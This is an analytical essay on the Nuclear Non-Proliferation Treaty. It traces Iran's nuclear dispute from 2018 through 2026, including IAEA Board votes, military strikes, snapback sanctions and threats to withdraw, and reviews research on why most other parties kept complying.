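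Saudi Arabia planned up to 16 power reactors and kept the option of enriching uranium, refusing to renounce it as the Emirates had. It also remained under reduced safeguards meant for states with almost no nuclear material, which exempted it from routine inspections. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that his country did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible".

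## Iran, 2018 to December 2026: military strikes, divided enforcers and a threat to leave

When President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. American oil sanctions were back in full by November, and Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under one million by the summer of 2019. Britain, France and Germany tried to save the deal by setting up a company to handle trade with Iran, but European firms feared losing access to dollars, and the company completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods.

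Iran stayed within the limits for another year, so it suffered the penalty for cheating while it was complying. Under the formula from the Iraq case, a penalty deters only to the extent that a cheater is more likely than a compliant state to suffer it (q − e). Iran now faced the sanctions whether or not it complied, so they gave it no reason to comply.

### From 3.67% to 60%

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, first on its stockpile and then on enrichment. It announced each step and offered to reverse it if the sanctions relief returned. When the three European governments opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the NPT if they took the case to the Security Council. They did not press the case. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, but 13 of the Council's 15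 members replied that a state could not use the procedures of a deal it had left.

Iran escalated faster after two attacks. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's weapons work before 2003. Parliament responded with a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections under the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in February 2021. That April an explosion wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, though it had no reactor that needed such fuel.

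The Biden administration negotiated for more than a year to bring the United States and Iran back into the deal. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, Iran rejected a draft agreement in 2022, and by May 2024 it had enough uranium enriched to 60% for three weapons if it enriched the material further. Over the following year, this stock nearly tripled, from about 142 kg to 409 kg. In the spring of 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

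### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board's noncompliance finding concerned material much older than the 60% uranium, which Iran had declared. In 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and inspectors who took samples there the next year found particles of processed uranium. They later found traces at other sites that Iran had never declared. The IAEA concluded that three of these sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it, though nobody outside Iran knows where.

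The Board spent five years asking for an explanation before it made the finding, as its votes show.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Called on Iran to let inspectors into two sites |
| June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Called on Iran to explain the uranium particles |
| November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Declared an explanation "essential and urgent" |
| June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Repeated the demand |
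| November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Asked the Director General for a full assessment |
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in noncompliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Asked for regular reports on the uranium stockpile |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Demanded a full inventory and access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Russia and China voted against every one of these resolutions. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) names Burkina Faso as the third opponent in June 2025.

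The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 constitute noncompliance. In June 2026 the Board only recalled that finding. Reuters gives the correct date, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing. The date affects how one judges both sides, because Iran was in breach before anyone bombed it, but the breach was a failure to account for the remains of a programme that had ended about 20 years earlier.

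The resolution also left the "timing and content" of the referral for later, wording the Board had used against Iran in September 2005. Iran responded the same day by declaring a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant the next morning, 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day.

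### The strikes and the return of sanctions

Israel attacked nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists until 24 June. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. Washington and Tehran had been negotiating since April and were due to hold another round of talks on 15 June.

IAEA inspectors were in Iran when the attack began. They stopped work, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. On the first day of the attack, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, reminded the Board that IAEA member states had declared in 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. He also said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

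Foreign aircraft had hit safeguarded sites before. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the US-led coalition bombed the reactors at Tuwaitha in 1991. But Israel has never joined the treaty, and the coalition was fighting over Kuwait. In 2025 the United States, the leading member of the core of enforcers and one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official texts, attacked Iranian plants because of their capabilities, although the IAEA was inspecting them.

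On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and on 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. They offered to postpone it if Iran resumed cooperation, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, as a British diplomat told the Security Council in the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. Iran partly met these conditions on 9 September, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would restart. But inspectors had not reached the bombed sites when the Council voted on 19 September, and only four members supported keeping the sanctions lifted. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) describes the terms of a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, which nine members voted down a week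 later. All six old resolutions applied again from 28 September.

Russia and China opposed the sanctions but could not block them, as the designers of the snapback mechanism intended. The mechanism could not make them enforce the sanctions, however. Russia, China and Iran say that the whole arrangement expired on 18 October 2025 and that the six resolutions are no longer in force. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, and Russia signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025 after using Iranian drones in Ukraine. Russia and China also veto new measures against North Korea, but they accept that the old ones are law, whereas the five permanent members disagree about whether any UN sanctions on Iran exist.

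On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

### The war of 2026 and the referral

Grossi attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and this time the war lasted months. According to the IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the Natanz plant, a heavy-water plant, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station.

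The damage spread to the United Arab Emirates, which had renounced enrichment. Grossi told the Board on 8 June that a drone had hit an electrical installation at the country's Barakah power station on 17 May, and that the station had then needed backup diesel generators.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June. On 10 June the Board told Iran to hand over a complete inventory of its nuclear material "without delay" and to let inspectors verify it. The United States and Iran reached an interim memorandum that month, but it did not reopen the other sites to inspectors, and fighting had resumed by September. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in the week of the next Board meeting American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

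The Board voted for the referral on 9 September, nearly 15 months after the finding. Russia, China and Niger opposed it, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the resolution, and 13 other Board members put their names to it, including Argentina, Chile, Japan, Peru and Romania. The Board's membership changes only once a year, after the IAEA's general conference in late September, so the same 35 states cast the last three votes in the table. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23 as states that had abstained began voting in favour. The American and Israeli war against Iran had not made these governments more willing to excuse it from inspections.

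The Council did little with the referral. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a new term for the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions, although 11 members supported it (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The Council's sanctions committee on Iran was already paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). On 27 October Grossi asked the Council to help him get immediate access. Russia disputed the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In 2006 both countries had voted to refer Iran to the Council and then for the first sanctions.

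### What inspectors can no longer verify

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of this kind of uranium within a month, but by December 2026 it had not seen any of the material for nearly 18 months.

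By the IAEA's measure, 440.9 kg is enough for ten weapons. The material would need further enrichment for a standard design, but most of the enrichment work is already done. Producing enough for one weapon takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, but only about 86 from 43 kg of 60% uranium if the waste still contains 5% uranium-235. A single linked group of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges, at roughly five units a year each, could in principle do that in about five weeks, in a hall small enough to hide.

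The IAEA has not been able to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. In November it told its members that it also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether there was nuclear material inside. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted.

Iran stored 20% and 60% uranium in the Isfahan tunnels, and satellite pictures from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly going in and out of the entrance. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site, which leaves up to 240 kg, enough for more than five weapons, with no presumed location.

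Letting the inspectors back would not fully repair this. If they recovered 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kg would be about enough for one weapon, and they could not easily tell whether it was under rubble, scattered by an explosion or hidden in a warehouse. Before the strikes, a gap of that size would have been strong evidence of diversion, but the bombing that set back Iran's ability to enrich also gave it an innocent explanation for almost any shortfall.

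Damage explains only part of Iran's refusal. The June 2025 strikes affected nine of its 22 declared facilities. Of the other 13, three are reactor units at Bushehr, two of them unfinished. The IAEA did not get into any of the ten remaining undamaged facilities, which include the Tehran research reactor, in the months before its June 2026 report. It also received no accounting reports, which Iran could have sent without admitting inspectors. In the quarter before the November Board meeting, inspectors again saw only Bushehr.

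### How the governments argue

Iran argues that a state cannot open its nuclear sites to inspectors while other states are bombing them. In February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the referral "dangerous and entirely counterproductive". Iran does not reject safeguards in principle. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Iran reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

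The four Western governments answer that safeguards are a legal duty and not something to trade. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they defend the referral by arguing that the Statute obliges the Board to report noncompliance, and that the Board had already postponed doing so five times (June, September and November 2025, and March and June 2026) to give Iran time to change course. Inspectors are ready to go, and the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep them out.

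Russia and China treat the matter as a technical one that the West has politicised. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) told the Board that nothing in the Director General's report called for a resolution. When the referral passed, the two countries joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis". In the Security Council, Russia argues that the 2015 arrangement ended on its due date, so the Council has nothing left to discuss on Iran's nuclear programme.

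Each side's argument has an obvious weakness. Iran's does not explain the ten undamaged facilities or the missing paperwork. The four Western governments are asking inspectors to enter a war zone, and one of the four is fighting the war. Russia and China voted in 2015 for the procedure whose result they now call void. The Western governments probably have the better legal argument, since a safeguards agreement contains no clause for suspending it in wartime. But with no prospect of enforcement, Iran has only its security to weigh, and a precise inventory of the surviving uranium would be very useful to anyone planning the next strike.

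### The bills in parliament

Iranian members of parliament have threatened withdrawal many times, usually when the Board or the Europeans were about to act, and in 2026 they went further.

- On 20 September they submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board, which controls the agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).
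- On 29 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider the proposal (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)).
- In mid-November members debated both withdrawal and a change in the country's nuclear doctrine, under which Iran renounces the bomb. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) notes that the result of the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack look less likely for the moment.
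- On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leadership decided on it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, carried his remarks from the Iranian news agency Fars.

Azizi's condition matters because the supreme leader and the Supreme National Security Council decide whether Iran leaves the treaty, and parliament would ratify their decision. As of early December 2026, Iran had not given notice of withdrawal under Article X.

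The members argue that Iran gained nothing by belonging to the treaty. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that one senior member, named Qashqavi, questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks. The treaty's text gives this complaint little support. The NPT does not promise to protect its parties from attack, and Iran did receive one of its few real benefits, access to foreign nuclear technology, in the form of Bushehr. Events support the complaint much more strongly. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, bombed a party that has none, with help from a state that the treaty recognises as a nuclear power, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested a weapon.

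Other governments can draw a different lesson from the same events. More than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states have no 60% uranium, and nobody has bombed them for their nuclear programmes. Iran was exposed because it stopped between their position and a bomb, with enough capacity to frighten its enemies but no weapon to deter them. The strikes strengthened the argument for staying well away from the threshold, which would persuade a cautious government, but also the argument for crossing it quickly and in secret, which might persuade a frightened one.

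If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, it could cite two rounds of air strikes on safeguarded plants as "extraordinary events", a stronger claim than North Korea's complaints about military exercises and biased inspectors. Critics would answer, as they did to North Korea, that a state cannot escape responsibility for an earlier breach by leaving.

### The review conference

The treaty's five-yearly review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document. The previous two conferences had also failed, but for other reasons. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia alone blocked the text over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station its army had occupied.

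Review conferences decide by consensus, so in 2026 the final document needed the consent of both the United States and Iran, which were at war. Iran had good reason to reject a text that criticised its noncompliance and ignored the air strikes, and the United States had equally good reason to reject one that did the reverse. There was little progress on disarmament to make a compromise easier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February without a replacement.

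These meetings are a poor gauge of how much the parties want the treaty, because they work by consensus and one objection can block an outcome that nearly everyone supports. Nearly all the parties still affirmed their commitment to the NPT, and none used the conference to give notice that it was leaving. They disagreed about who was damaging the treaty. But three failures in a row have left the parties without an agreed position on attacks against safeguarded plants.

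### What other governments did and what they said

A treaty starts to unravel when governments change what they do, so their actions are better evidence than their speeches. Since June 2025, Iran has refused inspections, but there is no public sign that any other government has done so, or that any government has given notice of withdrawal or run a secret nuclear programme.

Saudi Arabia has the most obvious motive, since its crown prince promised in 2018 to match an Iranian bomb. Most of its formal steps have put it under closer inspection. In 2024 it asked the IAEA to end its reduced safeguards, and ordinary ones now apply, though it still has no Additional Protocol. In November 2025 it and the United States announced that they had finished negotiating a civilian nuclear energy agreement, which critics fear will allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

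Saudi Arabia has also looked for protection. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, under which each treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that his country's capabilities would be available to the Saudis, then denied that this meant nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with the United States in November, but the Senate has not approved it as a treaty, so it binds future presidents less firmly than the American commitments to Japan and South Korea.

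Turkey has mostly just talked. In 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said he did not accept that other countries had nuclear-tipped missiles but told Turkey it could not have them. Turkey has no enrichment plant, and the Russian power reactors it is buying come with Russian fuel. It has the Additional Protocol in force and still hosts American nuclear bombs.

In Europe the worry is about Russia and the reliability of the United States, and has little to do with Iran. In March 2025 Poland's president asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. The same month Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons and that he was discussing France's offer to extend its deterrent. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal and involve European allies more closely in its nuclear exercises.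 Poland's government has not proposed leaving the NPT.

That restraint is informative because Poland does leave treaties when it thinks they endanger it. In 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Lithuania also left the convention on cluster munitions. Russia belongs to neither. These five neighbours of a dangerous state acted within months of one another, much as the unravelling argument predicts, but all of them stayed in the NPT. Landmines are cheap, available at once and unlikely to drive away a country's allies. A Polish bomb would take years to build, and Poland might lose the American protection that it wants most.

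None of this proves that the treaty is healthy, because a secret programme would not appear in a list of official acts. Iraq's went undiscovered for a decade. Where parties are visibly shifting, they are coming to rely on other states' nuclear weapons. Many non-aligned parties already regard such arrangements as contrary to the spirit of the treaty, and each new one makes it harder to persuade them that restraint is the norm.

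### If Iran leaves

Analysts have argued for more than 15 years about what an Iranian bomb would do to the region. Eric Edelman, Andrew Krepinevich and Evan Montgomery warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2011 that it would probably set off further proliferation, with Saudi Arabia and Turkey the most likely to follow. In a 2013 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Colin Kahl, Melissa Dalton and Matthew Irvine instead expected Saudi Arabia to build up its conventional forces, keep its options open with a civilian nuclear programme and seek a security guarantee from Pakistan or the United States. Saudi policy in 2025 looked much like this, although Iran had no bomb.

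Neither study dealt with a withdrawal after an attack, and leaving the treaty is a different step from building a weapon. North Korea took nearly four years to go from leaving to building one. People who expect Iran's exit to do limited damage can point out that inspectors have already lost sight of the uranium, so little information would be lost. North Korea's neighbours stayed in the treaty after it left and after it built a bomb. Leaving would also hurt Iran. Its safeguards agreement would lapse with its membership, and the suppliers' rules that Russia helped to write forbid new nuclear sales to a country without full safeguards. Russia and China would find it harder to defend Iran's programme as peaceful, and the United States and Israel would probably treat the withdrawal notice as a reason to strike.

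An Iranian withdrawal could do more damage than North Korea's did, partly because countries in the region are less well protected. Japan and South Korea hosted American troops and had long-standing defence treaties with the United States when North Korea left. Gulf states also host American forces, but in 2026 that made them targets, and Saudi Arabia has no defence treaty as strong. Iran also starts with far more material than North Korea had, enough for about ten weapons if its uranium enriched to 60% survived. Countries with no quarrel with Iran would also hear the argument that membership protects nobody from a state that had been a member for 56 years.

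If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, the division among the enforcers would matter most in the three months before it took effect. In 2009 the Security Council promised to take up any withdrawal "without delay". Russia and China now reject any Council role on Iran's nuclear program, and they could veto anything the other members proposed in that time.

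## Why the others kept complying: the explanations tested

Saying the treaty "survived" can mean that states stayed members, that they went without nuclear weapons, or that someone corrected the breaches. The treaty has done much better on membership and restraint than on correcting breaches.

In 56 years, only one party has announced that it was leaving the treaty. But this is a weak test, because a state that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by staying. American power also partly explains why membership has held. According to *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of the 1995 conference, American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the parties to make the treaty permanent.

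Restraint has held nearly as well. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 states, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, that have run a weapons programme since 1968. Nine of them were parties for at least part of the programme: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. That is about one party in twenty. Only North Korea went on to test a bomb, after announcing its exit. No state has built a weapon while under the treaty's safeguards, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

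The treaty has a poor record of correcting breaches. Seven of the nine programmes ended, but mostly because of war, air strikes, American pressure or a change of government. The official process, in which the Board finds a breach and refers it to the Security Council for action, did not stop any of them on its own. North Korea has kept its bombs, and the Iran case is still open. The question is why so few other parties started a programme when those that did often went unpunished for years.

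### The track record

Kaplow starts from the same premise as the unravelling argument, that a state's gain from complying depends on how many others comply. Each state therefore has a minimum level of compliance by others below which it would rather cheat. When the UN secretary-general asked governments in 1962 on what terms they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to do the same. Nobody can observe the true level of compliance, so governments have to judge it from the treaty's recent history.

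To test this, Kaplow recorded whether each party except the five nuclear powers had a weapons programme in each year from 1968 to 2010, giving up to 5,662 observations. He compared this with the treaty's recent trend, the number of parties with programmes that year minus the number three years earlier. His fuller models also control for income, technical help from the IAEA, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals and alliances. One additional violator over three years is associated with roughly double the odds that a party has a programme. For most parties the odds are so low that doubling them hardly matters. But for a party that resembles past violators, a shift from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one adds about 25 percentage points to the probability of having a programme.

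Kaplow tested whether states were simply reacting to their neighbours, which would produce a similar pattern. The result held when he counted only violations outside a state's own region. Members were also about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek a bomb when the trend was improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. Membership should not have made such a difference if states were only afraid of each other's bombs.

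This supports part of the unravelling argument, but the treaty did not unravel. A rough calculation may help explain why. If "slightly improving to slightly worsening" means going from one violator fewer to one violator more, each additional violator adds about 12 percentage points to the chance that a high-risk party cheats. For cheating to spread by itself, each new cheater would have to draw in at least one more on average, which would take about eight high-risk parties that were not already cheating. The treaty may have come close to that threshold in the 1970s, when Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Iran and West Germany were all considering or pursuing weapons, but it probably has not since.

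The effect also wears off if no other state soon follows the violator. Kaplow measures a change over three years, so a new violator worsens the trend for three years and then drops out of it. A treaty with a steady five cheaters has the same trend as a treaty with none. The same mechanism can work in the treaty's favour. The 1990s, when South Africa, Argentina and Ukraine joined, were the only decade of the nuclear age in which no state started a new programme.

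Some of Kaplow's result may come from how he measured things.

- He dates programmes by when they began, and Iraq's began in the 1970s, so the shock of July 1991 does not appear in his data as bad news. He reran the analysis on the assumption that poorer, unallied or distant states take five years to learn of a programme, and the result held, but outsiders took far longer than that to learn about Iraq.
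- The trend is a single figure for the whole world each year, so it picks up anything else that pushed several states towards a bomb at once. South Korea and Taiwan both worked on one while the United States was pulling back from Asia.
- A state's own programme appears to be part of the count, which would create some correlation automatically. The check that used only other regions removes this problem.

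The effect is probably real but smaller than the estimates. There is also some direct evidence that governments think this way. Kaplow's chapter *Compliance* (2022), from a later book, uses Japan as its example. A Japanese defence study of 1994–95 decided against nuclear weapons, and it counted the possible breakdown of the treaty among the costs. Japan, unlike Malta, had reason to think that its own cheating could bring down the treaty. For a few large states, the threat of general collapse may work much as the simple model assumes.

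### Threats that leave no trace

Enforcement seems feeble if one looks only at the sanctions the United States has imposed. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), reviewing Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, cite his count that sanctions on an existing programme succeeded in three of 22 cases.

Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions works mainly by deterring governments from starting a weapons programme. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend on American trade, aid or troops. If the threat is credible, those 15 never start. The other five have little to lose, so they start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. An observer would see sanctions fail in all five cases, although the threat had prevented 15 other programmes. Sanctions can still work after a programme has begun if its leaders underestimated the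 sanctions they would face. South Korea and Taiwan began before Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, and Iran probably did not expect so many countries to join in.

The same facts would appear if the 15 had never wanted a bomb, so Miller looks at timing, using a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000. If states that depended on the United States held back only because they felt safe, dependence should have been linked to restraint both before and after the American laws. He finds that dependence discouraged nuclear programmes after 1976, whether or not he controlled for NPT membership.

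Reviewers found the dates less conclusive than Miller did. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the treaty took effect in 1970, so the periods after the treaty and after the laws overlap almost entirely, and a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. Julia Macdonald added that the main exporters began coordinating at the same time. Jayita Sarkar doubted that the threat was consistent enough to deter anyone, since Washington sent nuclear fuel to India under presidential waivers and overlooked Pakistan's programme during the Afghan war.

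The files on South Korea and Taiwan partly explain why other parties kept complying, because they show American officials threatening governments that then gave way. They are weaker evidence about the many governments that never started a weapons program, since there was no confrontation to record.

Andrew Coe, another reviewer, disputed Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argued that France and Pakistan ignored American inducements because they expected to receive them whatever they did. The model of a targeted response supports him. With δ = 0.95, a reward worth 0.95 a year that a state receives only while it complies gives it as much incentive to comply as a penalty of 1.

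### Washington and Moscow

American threats would have been much less effective if the Soviet Union had given its own allies nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015, *Journal of Politics*) argue that the two superpowers colluded to keep other states from getting them. Each might have liked its own allies to have the bomb, but if one permitted it, so would the other. Neither would then gain much on its rival, and both would lose influence over allies that could now defend themselves.

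The number of willing parties also matters in their argument, because coercion takes so many resources that even two superpowers can coerce only a few states. The rest must comply willingly, and they are more willing if they expect the superpowers to deal with states that don't. Coe and Vaynman support this with documents from the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have reduced proliferation substantially.

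Other work describes the same division of labour. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models a superpower choosing a mix of bribes and threats. In the model, states with little to lose join on the treaty's standard terms, those with more to lose get a private deal, and the superpower excludes and punishes the most reluctant. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that, without a cartel, competing exporters would have sold the means to make a bomb to more buyers, and that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked this route for a long time.

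The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman give too little weight to the wider Cold War. He argues that the Soviet Union wanted above all to keep the bomb from West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other (in Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). A desire to keep allies dependent should have outlasted the Cold War, but a motive based on West Germany and nuclear parity could fade, which would make Russia's reported help to North Korea since 2022 easier to understand.

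### Protection

In Kaplow's data, parties with a defence pact with a nuclear power had at least ten times the odds of pursuing a bomb, other things being equal, although security guarantees should make restraint more attractive. This doesn't mean that alliances cause proliferation, because great powers make pacts with states in danger, which also have more reason to want a bomb. Of the nine parties that ran programmes, at least four (South Korea, Taiwan, Romania and North Korea) had such a pact at some point. South Korea and Taiwan worked hardest on a bomb when they doubted American protection, and a yes-or-no variable for having a pact doesn't measure whether a government trusts it.

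The better evidence comes from East Asia, where Washington renewed its promises after North Korea's first test and after President Yoon's remark in 2023, and its allies stayed in the treaty. Even there, the historian Hal Brands, another reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68*, wonders how much of the effect came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there. A capable ally may also extract the promise. Japanese defence officials argued in a 1974 memorandum that the United States would offer Japan a stronger guarantee if it could build a bomb.

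About 30 non-nuclear-weapon states are in NATO or have a similar American guarantee, so protection cannot explain why the other 150 or so comply. But those 30 include many of the states that could build a bomb most quickly.

### Norms and reputation

Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), studied why Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany gave up or never pursued the bomb. Using ideas from social psychology, she argued that a government may become convinced that it should not have nuclear weapons, may want to resemble countries it admires, or may conform without conviction to gain the rewards of good standing. In her account, the treaty gave people inside these governments who opposed the bomb a stronger argument and made things harder for those who supported it.

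Evidence of this kind is hard to trust because a leader who gave in to an American threat would rather say that he acted on principle. Opinion polls are a partial check. Most Japanese still supported the non-nuclear principles after North Korea's first test, while most South Koreans now want a national bomb, although both countries face North Korea and have American protection. Norms may well be part of the explanation in Japan, but South Korea has refrained from building a bomb without much public attachment to them.

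The landmine ban relies more on stigma than on force. In 2025, five states near Russia gave notice that they were leaving it, but they stayed in the NPT. Their decision to leave the ban suggests that although stigma may deter a government that is tempted, it is not enough to restrain one that is frightened.

### The treaty's own effect

The treaty might also restrain states directly. It gives them information about one another, gives them more to lose by cheating, and gives domestic groups, such as power companies that need foreign fuel, an interest in compliance. It is hard to establish whether the treaty has had this effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 quantitative studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

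The main objection is that states which don't want a bomb are the most likely to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead. Suppose that 20 of 200 states want a bomb. The other 180 join the treaty, along with ten of the 20, and all 20 start programmes. The treaty has stopped nobody, yet only about 5% of its members have a programme, compared with 100% of non-members.

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this by matching. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year from its observable circumstances, then compared members with non-members that looked similar. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Applied to all 186 non-nuclear-weapon states, those rates would mean about 12 states with a programme in a typical year without the treaty and about two with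 it. This is only an illustration, since the matched countries are not a random sample.

Matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and governments that want a bomb try to hide their intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to overturn their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question, because nobody can rerun history without the treaty.

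Lack of interest in weapons clearly does not explain why some members belonged to the treaty. The Shah of Iran ratified it, and a later government inherited the commitment. South Korea ratified because American loans depended on it, and kept working on a bomb. The treaty may help in such cases by identifying cheaters. In Kaplow's earlier study of enforcement, members that sought weapons faced four to eight times the odds of sanctions. If that is right, much of the treaty's effect works through the enforcers, and the two explanations should not compete.

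### How many states could have cheated?

Most parties either do not want a bomb or lack the means to build one. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). Even so, Kaplow counts Brazil among the 16 states with a weapons programme. Libya wanted a bomb and had the money, but lacked people who could assess its own warhead drawings.

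There is no agreed count of states that could build a bomb. In 2004 ElBaradei cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how. The 16 states that have had weapons programmes since 1968 also wanted a bomb, and nine of them were parties to the treaty. The false-alarm formula from the first section, c/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99^n), shows how these numbers would affect an agreement that collapses after any alarm, if each state has a 1% chance a year of setting one off by mistake.

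| Who sets off alarms and reacts to them | Number | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait for the first | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | 190 | 85% | 14 months | 1.2c |
| States with the know-how | 40 | 33% | 3 years | 2.7c |
| States with a programme since 1968 | 16 | 15% | 7 years | 5.2c |
| Parties with a programme since 1968 | 9 | 9% | 12 years | 7.6c |
| Four rivals in one region | 4 | 4% | 25 years | 11.4c |

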